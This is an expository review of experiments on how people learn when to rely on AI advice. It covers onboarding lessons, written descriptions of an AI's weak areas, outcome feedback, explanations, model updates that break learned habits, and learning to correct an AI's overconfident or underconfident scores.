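Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, started from the theory that people facing a new case recall a similar example and do what worked there, or follow their old habits if no example is similar enough. The researchers' algorithm picks the example that would prevent the most errors by such a learner, then repeatedly adds the next most useful one. If the theory holds and each example's lesson is right for all the cases similar to it, the chosen set achieves at least 63% of the error reduction possible with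 a set of that size. On an image task, simulated learners who followed the theory improved from 91% to 96% correct after four examples.

Real people learned less. In the main experiment, 150 crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages on 11 topics and could let a simulated AI answer instead. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty of the workers went through nine teaching examples. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic, then wrote a rule in their own words. They could reread their rules during the test, but had to decide whether to use the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

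The two groups scored almost the same overall, 58.2 and 57.6 on a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer. The taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Since only the untaught group could see the AI's answers, the comparison probably understates the teaching's effect.

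Half of the taught group wrote accurate rules. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. People with accurate rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, although careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

Even people with accurate rules often didn't follow them. The AI's wrong answers scored nothing, so the reported averages imply that these people let the AI answer about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong. On the nine topics they had studied, following their rules would have brought these figures close to 100% and 0%.

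A third group of 50 solved nine examples with feedback, wrote rules and looked at nine more examples. They saw highlighted words in each passage but no contrasting examples or topic words. Only 14 of them found the right rules, and the group scored 52.9 overall. This suggests that people need help generalizing from single cases, and that practice with feedback does not give them enough. But the two groups also studied different examples, which may explain part of the gap.

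### How a program can write the lessons

If half of the learners can't work out the rule, a trainer can simply tell them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed an algorithm, IntegrAI, that finds the rules and puts them into words. It works like this:

1. People do the task alone and then with the AI. The researchers record their answers and how often they use the AI's. For a task with road images, 25 people supplied data on 400 images, and statistical models used these to estimate what people would do on the rest.
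2. Another model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. These lists place every case at a point in an abstract space.
3. The algorithm searches this space for a region, defined by a centre and a radius, in which people would do better if they always used the AI's answer or always ignored it.
4. It keeps the region if it is neither too small nor too large, if the same instruction is right for most of its cases, and if the instruction would prevent enough errors. Then it looks for the next region, assuming that people already follow the earlier instructions.
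5. A language model reads 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside it, and describes the region in a sentence. The algorithm then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and asks for a better description. It repeats this several times.

In one example, the region consisted of night-time pictures of empty highways. The first description mentioned highways, night and weather but not the absence of cars. After the algorithm added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

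The fourth step depends on a quantity that the researchers call gain:

Gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the instruction

IntegrAI looks for mistakes in reliance, which don't always occur where the AI makes the most errors. Suppose a librarian who can look up answers herself relies on the AI for 100 questions about local history. The AI gets 40 wrong, and she would get 25 wrong, so the lesson "Ignore the AI on local history" has a gain of 15. If she already ignores the AI on those questions, the gain is 0, and the algorithm won't teach that lesson however often the AI fails.

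Each region becomes a lesson. The learner first does a case from it with the AI's help, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next they see a description of the region, an instruction to use or ignore the AI, the accuracy of the AI and of people on cases in that region, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

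Mozannar and colleagues tested this training on two tasks. In one, people looked at blurred road images and said whether each showed a traffic light. The AI gave its answer and its confidence, and drew a box around any light it detected. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Each experimental group had about 50 people. During the test, some groups also saw recommendations on whether to use the AI for the current case.

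| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Full onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Full onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice with feedback only | 80.4% | – |

In the traffic light task, full onboarding raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points over no onboarding, and people who had it were more accurate than the AI alone. They pressed the "Use AI Answer" button for 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% without onboarding. When they also saw recommendations, they pressed it for 66.5% of images but were no more accurate, so they relied on the AI more without getting better at judging when to rely on it.

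Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. Recommendations without onboarding seemed to lower accuracy by about 5 points and add six seconds per question, although the accuracy drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that onboarding failed here because GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants, and because its explanations sometimes included statements that it could not answer.

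Another possible reason is that the comparison group already had much of the information. Before the test, everyone who worked with an AI saw a card with its accuracy in various categories. For the exam questions, the card listed GPT-3.5's accuracy as 85% on management and marketing, 60% on elementary maths and 42% on "global facts". This was already task information in a form that people could easily use, so the experiment tested whether longer lessons add anything to such a card, not whether people benefit from knowing where the AI errs.

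The traffic-light card was less useful. It listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, but someone trying to work out whether an image contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. A lesson is only useful if the overseer can tell which category an image belongs to before knowing the answer.

### Did the lesson or the practice help?

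The last row of the table comes closest to testing practice alone. That group did practice cases with the AI and received feedback, but saw no descriptions, instructions or galleries. Their accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with no onboarding, but this gain was not significant. Full onboarding produced a significant gain of 5.4 points, so Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task does not explain the whole effect.

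This inference is weak because the relevant comparison is between the two trained groups. The group with full onboarding scored 2.2 points higher, and the published standard errors give that difference a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 5.9. The lessons might have more than doubled the benefit of practice or added nothing. Detecting a true difference of 2.2 points with 80% probability would take about 300 people per group.

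The two groups also practised on different images, because a rival algorithm chose the examples for the feedback-only group. Even a clear difference between the groups could therefore have come from better examples. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same examples and right answers, and show the descriptions and instructions to only one.

The wording of the descriptions gives reason to doubt that people learned much from them. One of the ten regions was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways", with varying weather, traffic and signs, which fits most pictures taken from a car. Several other descriptions were hardly more specific. People may have learned more from the galleries, or from seeing how often the AI was right when they were wrong.

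### Descriptions without practice

Written descriptions can also appear beside the cases, without any training. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this with 225 people in three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a short warning about the kinds of case where the AI often failed. The procedure they describe includes no feedback on people's answers, so any benefit of the warnings would not depend on feedback.

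The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control its errors. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases from one difficult group and one of five from another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although participants had heard that it was 90%.

On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the AI's answers and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, the comparison that would isolate the effect of the warnings. With about 23 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. On the satellite images, the groups did not differ overall. People labelled about 90% of them correctly without help, and noticed the AI's errors unprompted.

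The warnings helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's labels did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, and the warnings removed that disadvantage. Once people knew that the AI confused the two species, they could look again and choose the other one.

Warnings did not improve accuracy on the difficult hotel reviews, even though using them took no skill at spotting fakes. Because a review is either truthful or deceptive, if the AI is correct on 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the opposite answer is correct on 80% of them. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it whenever a warning appeared would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Average accuracy in every group was below the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know what to do with the warnings. An instruction such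 as "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than a percentage.

The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again.

### Predicting a language model's failures

It still matters why the lessons about GPT-3.5's weak subjects did not help, even though the model is long obsolete. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined whether there were error patterns worth teaching, whether algorithms could find them, and whether the 2023 experiment had measured the right thing.

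They judge a group of questions by two numbers:

Coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the AI's errors

Error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose the AI at the reference desk gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 12 of those errors are among 30 obscure questions. A lesson about obscure questions would have a coverage of 60% (12 of the 20 errors) and an error ratio, wrong answers divided by right ones, of 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. Stringham and colleagues treat a ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough to teach. Most answers are still right at that ratio, so a lesson like "don't use the AI for these" helps only if the person has a better way to answer. For an overseer who can only accept or reject answers, "check these first" would be a better lesson.

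Such patterns existed, but they varied a lot between models. On a set of school maths problems, five skills met the standard for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill did for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. An overseer who learned that one lesson perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten errors. If this holds for later models, trainers will have fewer broad weaknesses to teach as models improve.

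IntegrAI described the known patterns poorly. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), its descriptions of GPT-3.5's weak areas in mathematics scored 2.4. A language model that was simply given all the failed questions and asked what they had in common scored about 4.5. Vague lessons may therefore partly explain why onboarding failed on the exam questions.

Accuracy may also have been the wrong measure, because someone can know that the AI will probably fail on a statistics question and still be unable to answer it themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore showed 20 people exam questions and asked only whether they would use the AI for each one. They then taught people the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and repeated the questions. Scores rose for 18 of the 20, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

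This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no untaught group, and people saw the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because crowdworkers in a pilot had often misunderstood the task or answered carelessly. The scoring may also have favoured the lessons. Some questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was apparently to recognise this, which nobody could do before learning the descriptions. Scores on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If five of the 20 questions were of this kind and counted towards the total score, they alone would have raised it by about 16 points. The reported gains were 20 points for people without a graduate background in computer science and 11 for the others.

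Such lessons can help people on some subjects and mislead them on others. Scores rose from 13% to 87% on global facts, which one description covered directly, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The lessons had said that the AI did well on sociology questions, and people seem to have applied this to moral questions, where it did badly. Overseers may need practice in deciding which cases a lesson covers, as well as the lesson itself.

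Some systems' errors may follow no pattern that users can see. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a small language model that runs on users' own devices. They trained a classifier to separate the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones using 15 features visible to users, but its AUC was only 0.55, barely better than guessing. Training people to read those features would therefore be of little use. A program that checked the model's answers for consistency cut confident false answers from 75% to 3%. Teaching people which topics the model gets wrong might still help if its errors cluster by topic, as GPT-3.5's did.

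### When an update makes the lessons wrong

A correct lesson can become harmful when the AI changes, even for the better. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts whether patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so she now trusts it where she should be most careful.

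The researchers tested this in their assembly-line game. Players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on objects covered by the old rule. If it had failed on blue squares, for instance, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players did better after the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule.

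A player who keeps following an outdated lesson can lose most of their earnings. Before the update, a player who accepts everything except blue squares earns $3.20 per 100 objects. If the update limits Marvin's errors to small blue squares, the same habit still earns $3.20, and learning the new rule raises this to $3.40. But if all 15 errors now fall on objects the player accepts, the player makes 65 correct acceptances and 15 wrong ones, and earns only $0.20.

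Bansal and colleagues measure the danger with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Out of 100 cases, an AI that goes from 80% to 85% accuracy with a score of 0.9 keeps 72 of its 80 right answers and fixes 13 of its 20 errors. It now makes 15 errors, and eight of them are on cases it used to get right, which the accuracy figures alone don't show.

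Ordinary retraining can produce much lower scores. The researchers trained simple models on 200 cases and again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The larger datasets made every model better, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

Training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

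A larger λ protects more of what users have learned. In tests, modest values made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while larger values reduced accuracy noticeably. The tests used small statistical models. A company that buys its AI cannot set λ, but it can keep a set of questions with known answers, run them through each new version, and look for questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. If many of these concern the same subject, the company's overseers need a new lesson before they use the update.

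## The AI advice experiments: outcome feedback, explanations and average reliance

Onboarding lessons require someone to work out beforehand where an AI errs. Showing people the right answer after each case, or explaining how the AI reached its prediction, is simpler and doesn't require this. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of help in two large experiments.

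### Predicting second dates

The participants, 800 in the first experiment and 711 in the second, read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They saw the couple's ages and races, how the two had rated each other on qualities such as sincerity, and how similar their interests were. Everyone first judged 12 couples without the AI's help, two of them for practice. They then saw an AI's estimate for each of the same couples and could revise their own. The AI classified about 79% of new couples correctly and was more accurate on average than the participants.

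Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned people to six groups. Three groups learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date, and three did not. Within each set of three, one group got no explanation, one saw how much weight the AI gave each factor overall (a global explanation), and one saw which factors had most influenced its estimate for that couple (a local explanation).

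To measure how far people moved towards the AI, the researchers used weight on advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and ends at 60% has moved half the distance, so the weight is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Ending at 90% would give 1.25, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting, and ending at 30% would give −0.25, which they call contradicting the AI. They call the measure itself behavioural trust, although it measures reliance. It becomes erratic when the person's first estimate is close to the AI's. Someone who moves from 75% to 85% when the AI's estimate is 80% gets a weight of 2 for a change of only 10 points. Ahn and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the two estimates were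 less than 15 points apart.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who got neither feedback nor explanations. Each effect is the midpoint of its published 95% confidence interval.

| | Weight on advice, first experiment | Weight on advice, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
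| Global explanation | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Local explanation | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback significantly raised reliance in both experiments. Explanations did so only once, when they were global, and that result depended on which close cases the researchers excluded. The intervals for feedback and explanations overlap, so the evidence that feedback raises reliance is stronger than the evidence that it raises reliance more than explanations do. Feedback significantly reduced error only in the first experiment, and explanations did not reduce it in either.

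The global explanations resembled task information. The AI was fairly accurate, so a list of the factors that mattered in its estimates was also a rough guide to what mattered for a second date. The explanations still didn't improve participants' accuracy, perhaps because participants could already see the AI's estimates, which weighted those factors.

The result for feedback may also depend on which couples participants judged. Everyone in both experiments judged the same couples, so the second experiment replicated the first only with new people. An AI that is right 79% of the time gets four or more wrong in about one in seven sets of ten. With such a set, the same kind of feedback might have lowered reliance.

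### Why accuracy rose less than reliance

Ahn and colleagues investigated why feedback had changed reliance more than accuracy. They found that feedback made people's responses to advice more extreme in both directions. Overshooting rose from 8.5% of cases to 21.3%, and contradicting the AI rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. They concluded that these responses cancelled part of the benefit.

There is better evidence that contradicting the AI made estimates worse. The average benefit of advice kept growing up to a weight of about 2, well past the point of fully adopting the AI's estimate, so moderate overshooting seems to have helped.

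This may be because the researchers measured absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a second date, 0 for none). Suppose the AI says 70% and such couples do meet again 70% of the time. Someone who also says 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while someone who says 100% has an expected absolute error of only 0.30. Expected squared error, the measure that determined participants' pay, is instead lower for the 70% estimate (0.21) than for the 100% estimate (0.30). People who learned from the feedback that every outcome is 0 or 1 could therefore have lowered their absolute error just by giving more extreme estimates. Ahn and colleagues also scored the estimates by squared error as a check, but their main results use absolute error.

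With feedback, participants who had relied heavily on the AI for one couple tended to rely on it more for the next, which the researchers interpret as trust growing with experience. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, people relied on it less for the next couple, and their error increased. Neither pattern appeared without feedback. These analyses were exploratory, and a link between neighbouring cases is weak evidence of a steady trend, but the drop in reliance after bad advice fits older research. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), failures of automation affect trust much more than successes do.

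In a noisy task, even good advice often makes a person's estimate worse. If someone moves their estimate from 50% to 70% to match a well-calibrated AI, they will end up further from the truth for three couples in ten. A person who relies less on the AI after each of these cases makes the same mistake as the students who abandoned a 70% rule when it failed.

### More acceptance without better judgment

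Weight on advice is calculated without using the correct answer, so it can't show whether people relied on the AI more when it was right. Feedback can raise average reliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can also do the reverse. Suppose an AI at the reference desk answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and an overseer accepts a random 60% of all its answers. The table compares two ways feedback might change the overseer's reliance.

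| | Before feedback | Accepts more of everything | Tells right from wrong better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 48 | 64 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Average reliance | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 56 | 68 | 72 |

An overseer who accepts more answers, both right and wrong, makes more correct decisions only because most of the answers are right. Readers also receive four more false answers than before. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same change would have reduced correct decisions from 48 to 44. An overseer who gets better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones stops eight more errors, with no change in average reliance.

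*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the first pattern in an experiment on how to display advice. With a richer interface, people followed right advice 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, but overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. The change for wrong advice was not statistically significant by itself. The share of good decisions rose from about 62% to 67% because the AI was right in 75% of cases. The paper concludes that people had not become better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

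People may start out very poor at telling right AI advice from wrong. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. They switched to a right answer 42% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and to a wrong answer 46% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 65% to 68%, because the AI was right on 78% of the questions.

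### A good aid and a poor one

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested feedback with an aid that was better than its users and one that was worse. Eighty students played factory inspectors, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether products were faulty. Half worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time and half with one that was right 70% of the time. Everyone practised with their aid for 80 trials and learned after each decision whether it was right. Over the next 200 trials, half of each group continued to receive this feedback and half did not.

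The researchers measured sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty products from sound ones. If both kinds of error were equally common, their figures mean that students working alone were right about 81% of the time. With the good aid, they were right 84% of the time without feedback and 89% with it. With the poor aid, they were right 79% of the time with or without feedback, slightly less often than when working alone. Yet feedback made people follow both aids' signals more. It did not significantly affect how much they said they trusted the aid, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it raised trust.

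The improvement with the good aid doesn't show that students had learned to spot its errors, because anyone who always followed it would have been right 90% of the time. The poor aid could also have helped a little if its errors were unrelated to the students' own. An inspector of their ability who gave its signals a little weight could then have been right about 84% of the time.

### Twenty hiring decisions

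Feedback doesn't always raise reliance, even in a large sample. In *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) asked 900 people with hiring experience to choose between two job candidates 20 times and predict each candidate's performance. Participants saw scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an unstructured interview, and a formula that weighted these 50%, 40% and 10%. The screen showed each score already multiplied by its weight, so participants only had to add three numbers to apply the formula.

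After each decision, people learned how far off their own predictions were, how far off the formula's were, both, or neither, depending on their group. The feedback did not change how often their choices matched the formula's. If the groups were equal in size, about 450 people got each kind of feedback and about 450 did not, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Only people who got no feedback on their own predictions moved away from the formula's predictions over time, but Thiele and colleagues describe these effects as close to zero.

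Participants had task information from the start, since they knew which scores best predicted performance. They may have agreed with the formula without using it, and they had less to learn from feedback. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain why the groups differed so little.

Noise probably mattered too. The researchers calculated each candidate's eventual performance from the formula plus a random error. By their description, a candidate with a predicted score of 50 would end up below 27 or above 73 about a third of the time. On a sample feedback screen, the person is slightly closer for one candidate (off by 6 points, against 6.9 for the formula) and the formula is much closer for the other (off by 22.1, against 47 for the person). Someone who saw 20 such screens would have had to keep a running average of the errors to find out whether their own predictions or the formula's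 were more accurate.

### Showing people how they compare with the AI

A summary of scores does this averaging for people. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) had students judge whether dots were moving left or right, and gave separate scores for easy and hard displays. Students working alone were right about 95% of the time on easy displays but only 53% on hard ones. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and everyone knew this, so the best policy was to use it for every hard display and no easy ones.

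In the second experiment, 162 students could request the algorithm's recommendation, which took a second to appear. They requested it on only 8% of easy trials. On hard trials, the rate was 40% among students who had practised on hard displays and 30% among those who had practised only on easy ones. Practising on hard displays did not make students better at judging them, but it may have led to more requests by showing students how poorly they did alone.

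Half of the students also saw a summary of their own scores after each block of 80 trials. The summaries had no overall effect on requests, but among students who had practised only on easy displays, they reduced requests from 24% of all trials to 15%. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the scores to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

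In the third experiment, the summaries also included the algorithm's scores. The 65 students requested help on about half of the hard trials and got 64% of them right, up from 52% in practice. They would have got about 70% right by always using the algorithm. Some students had received a hint that this was the best strategy, but they did not request help significantly more often than the others. Because everyone saw both scores and the researchers had also changed the bonus scheme, the experiment can't show whether the comparison increased requests.

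These students did use advice selectively, but mostly by type of display. On easy displays, they could see when the algorithm was wrong and often overruled it. On hard ones, they accepted on average at least 83% of the recommendations they had requested, whether these were right or wrong. Early mistakes discouraged them less than bad advice discouraged participants in the dating experiments. Even students who at first saw the algorithm make only mistakes on easy displays often used it later for hard ones. Liang and colleagues think knowing the algorithm's accuracy had prepared the students for errors.

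Chen and colleagues tested a chart that compared people's accuracy with the AI's as they worked. It did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.092), contrary to the paper's abstract. People's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice fell slightly, but not significantly. Only 18 people saw the chart, too few for a before-and-after comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a change smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also found no benefit from feedback intended to calibrate trust, but found that more transparent advice helped people use automation more accurately.

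### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how much evidence people saw, how large the accuracy gap was, and whether people saw their own scores.

| Experiment | Cases with feedback | Accuracy: person alone, then aid | Feedback on | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | 12 | AI better on average | Right answer | Rose |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, good aid | 280 | 81%, 90% | Own decision | Rose |
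| Wiczorek and Meyer, poor aid | 280 | 81%, 70% | Own decision | Rose |
| Thiele and colleagues | 20 | Not reported | Own errors, formula's errors or both | No change in choices |
| Liang and colleagues, second experiment | 480, in six summaries | Easy: 95%, 70%; hard: 53%, 70% | Own scores | No overall change |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | 65%, 78% | Own and AI's scores | No significant change in calibration |

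Twelve or twenty cases are too few to reveal most accuracy gaps. If an inspector is right 81% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree in about a quarter of cases, and the aid is right in about two thirds of those. By the formula used earlier for checked answers, the inspector would need to see the outcomes of 60 to 70 disagreements, which would take roughly 250 cases, to be reasonably sure that the aid is the better judge. The students who received feedback throughout had 280 cases, including training. The participants in the dating experiments changed their reliance after far fewer, so people evidently don't wait for enough evidence. After only a few outcomes, the direction of the change depends partly on luck.

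People notice a very large gap much sooner. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people responded differently to an assistant that had always been right and one that had always been wrong after four rounds in which they saw the right answers. Liang's students could probably also tell, without seeing a score, that they were guessing on hard displays.

Without feedback, people may fail to notice even a large improvement. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which an aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, yet the trust of users, who received no direct feedback on performance, kept falling. The aid's poor start probably contributed, because trust rose in another group whose aid began at 70% reliability. Neither group received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much feedback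 would have helped.

Showing people their own scores does not reliably change what they do. It did not change the choices of the hiring professionals or of people in the second juror experiment, and some of Liang's students asked for less help. Separate scores for recognisable types of case can show people which cases to leave to the AI, which an overall score can't do. For the overseer at the reference desk, the most useful feedback might be a record of disagreements, such as "You rejected 40 answers on obscure subjects, and 30 were wrong. You rejected 40 on well-known subjects, and 10 were wrong." None of these experiments tested such a display, but it would show the overseer where their doubts deserve more weight.

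## The confidence-score experiment: learning to correct an AI's stated certainty

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), most participants learned within about nine minutes to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even when the AI overstated or understated its confidence. The only help they received was seeing the correct answers. In most other AI advice experiments, seeing the correct answers changed how much people relied on the AI but didn't clearly improve their ability to spot its errors.

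### Fifty answers and one number

On each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour a simulated AI had picked as the most common, and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Every colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful cue. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every answer would have scored 50%.

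Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to one of four AIs, which differed only in how their confidence scores related to the truth. The typical scores below are the medians of the score distributions used in the experiment.

| AI's scores | Typical score when right, when wrong | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73%, 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
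| Overconfident | 88%, 50% | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50%, 12% | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27%, 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI's stated confidence needed a large correction. The distributions imply that its answers were right about 95% of the time when it stated 80% confidence, but only about a quarter of the time when it stated 70%. At first, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

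These gains came from people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the standard AI, the share of right answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. Their average reliance fell only from 60% to 54%.

The average for the reversed scores combines people who learned to use them with many who did not. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of the people in this condition as non-learners because their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. If the non-learners were guessing, the rest must have averaged about 84%, nearly as high as people with the other AIs. Most people initially expect high confidence to mean that an answer is more likely to be correct. That expectation was roughly right for the other three AIs but wrong for the one with reversed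 scores. Misleading expectations had also made learning harder in Adelman's experiments.

### A model of how people correct the scores

Li and Steyvers describe each participant's beliefs with a curve that maps the AI's stated confidence to the accuracy the participant expects. The curve becomes a straight line when both are expressed in log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and −2.20 at 10%.

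log odds of expected accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is baseline trust, which sets how often the person expects the AI to be right when its confidence is 50%, and *w* is sensitivity, or how strongly the person responds to differences between scores. Someone with a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with a *w* of 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a sign that the AI is wrong.

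After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the prediction error, the gap between what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and what the person expected:

error = outcome − expected accuracy

new b = b + learning rate × error

new w = w + learning rate × error × log odds of stated confidence

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised to explain Pavlovian conditioning. The following example uses the average starting values in the fitted model, a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, and a single learning rate of 0.18, the centre of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting. In this example, the AI is 90% confident and wrong.

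1. The log odds of expected accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so the person expects the AI to be right with a probability of 0.89.
2. The error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. Baseline trust falls by 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.16, to 0.44.
4. Sensitivity falls by 0.16 × 2.20 = 0.35, to 0.34.
5. With these new values, the log odds for a 90% score are 1.18, which is a probability of 0.76.

One confident error therefore lowers the person's trust in 90% scores by 13 points. If the AI had been right, the same rule would have raised that trust by only one point, because the person already expected a correct answer. The error also raises the accuracy the person expects at a stated confidence of 10%, from 0.29 to 0.43, because high and low scores now both seem less informative.

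Over the 50 trials, sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to about 2.8 for all the AIs except the reversed one. Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. With the final values for the overconfident AI, people expected an answer to be right more often than not once its score passed about 66%, compared with about 25% at the start. The best cut-off was 75%, so they had made most of the necessary correction.

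In the model, non-learners' sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence started out positive and ended at 0.01, compared with −2.15 for learners. This suggests that non-learners stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but never began treating it as a bad one.

The full model gives each person four learning rates, with separate rates for *b* and *w* after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29), while sensitivity changed much more after right answers (0.55 against 0.05). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. But fitting the model to people who succeeded could produce this pattern even if nobody gave more weight to informative outcomes. To become accurate with this AI, people had to lower *b* and raise *w*. In the model, only wrong answers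 can lower *b*, and with this AI *w* increases mostly after right answers.

Participants never stated a probability, so the evidence that their calibration improved is indirect. Li and Steyvers compared the share of answers that people accepted at each score with the share that were right. This comparison works when nearly all the answers at a given score are right or nearly all are wrong. In a noisier task, if answers of one type are right 80% of the time, the best policy is to accept them all, but an overseer who did so would get a calibration error of 20 points on this measure.

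### Why right answers were enough

The confidence score was an exceptionally strong cue. Someone who knew the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time, and the distributions imply an AUC above 0.99. Even the standard scores were far from calibrated in the strict sense, since an answer scored at 70% was right more than 99% of the time.

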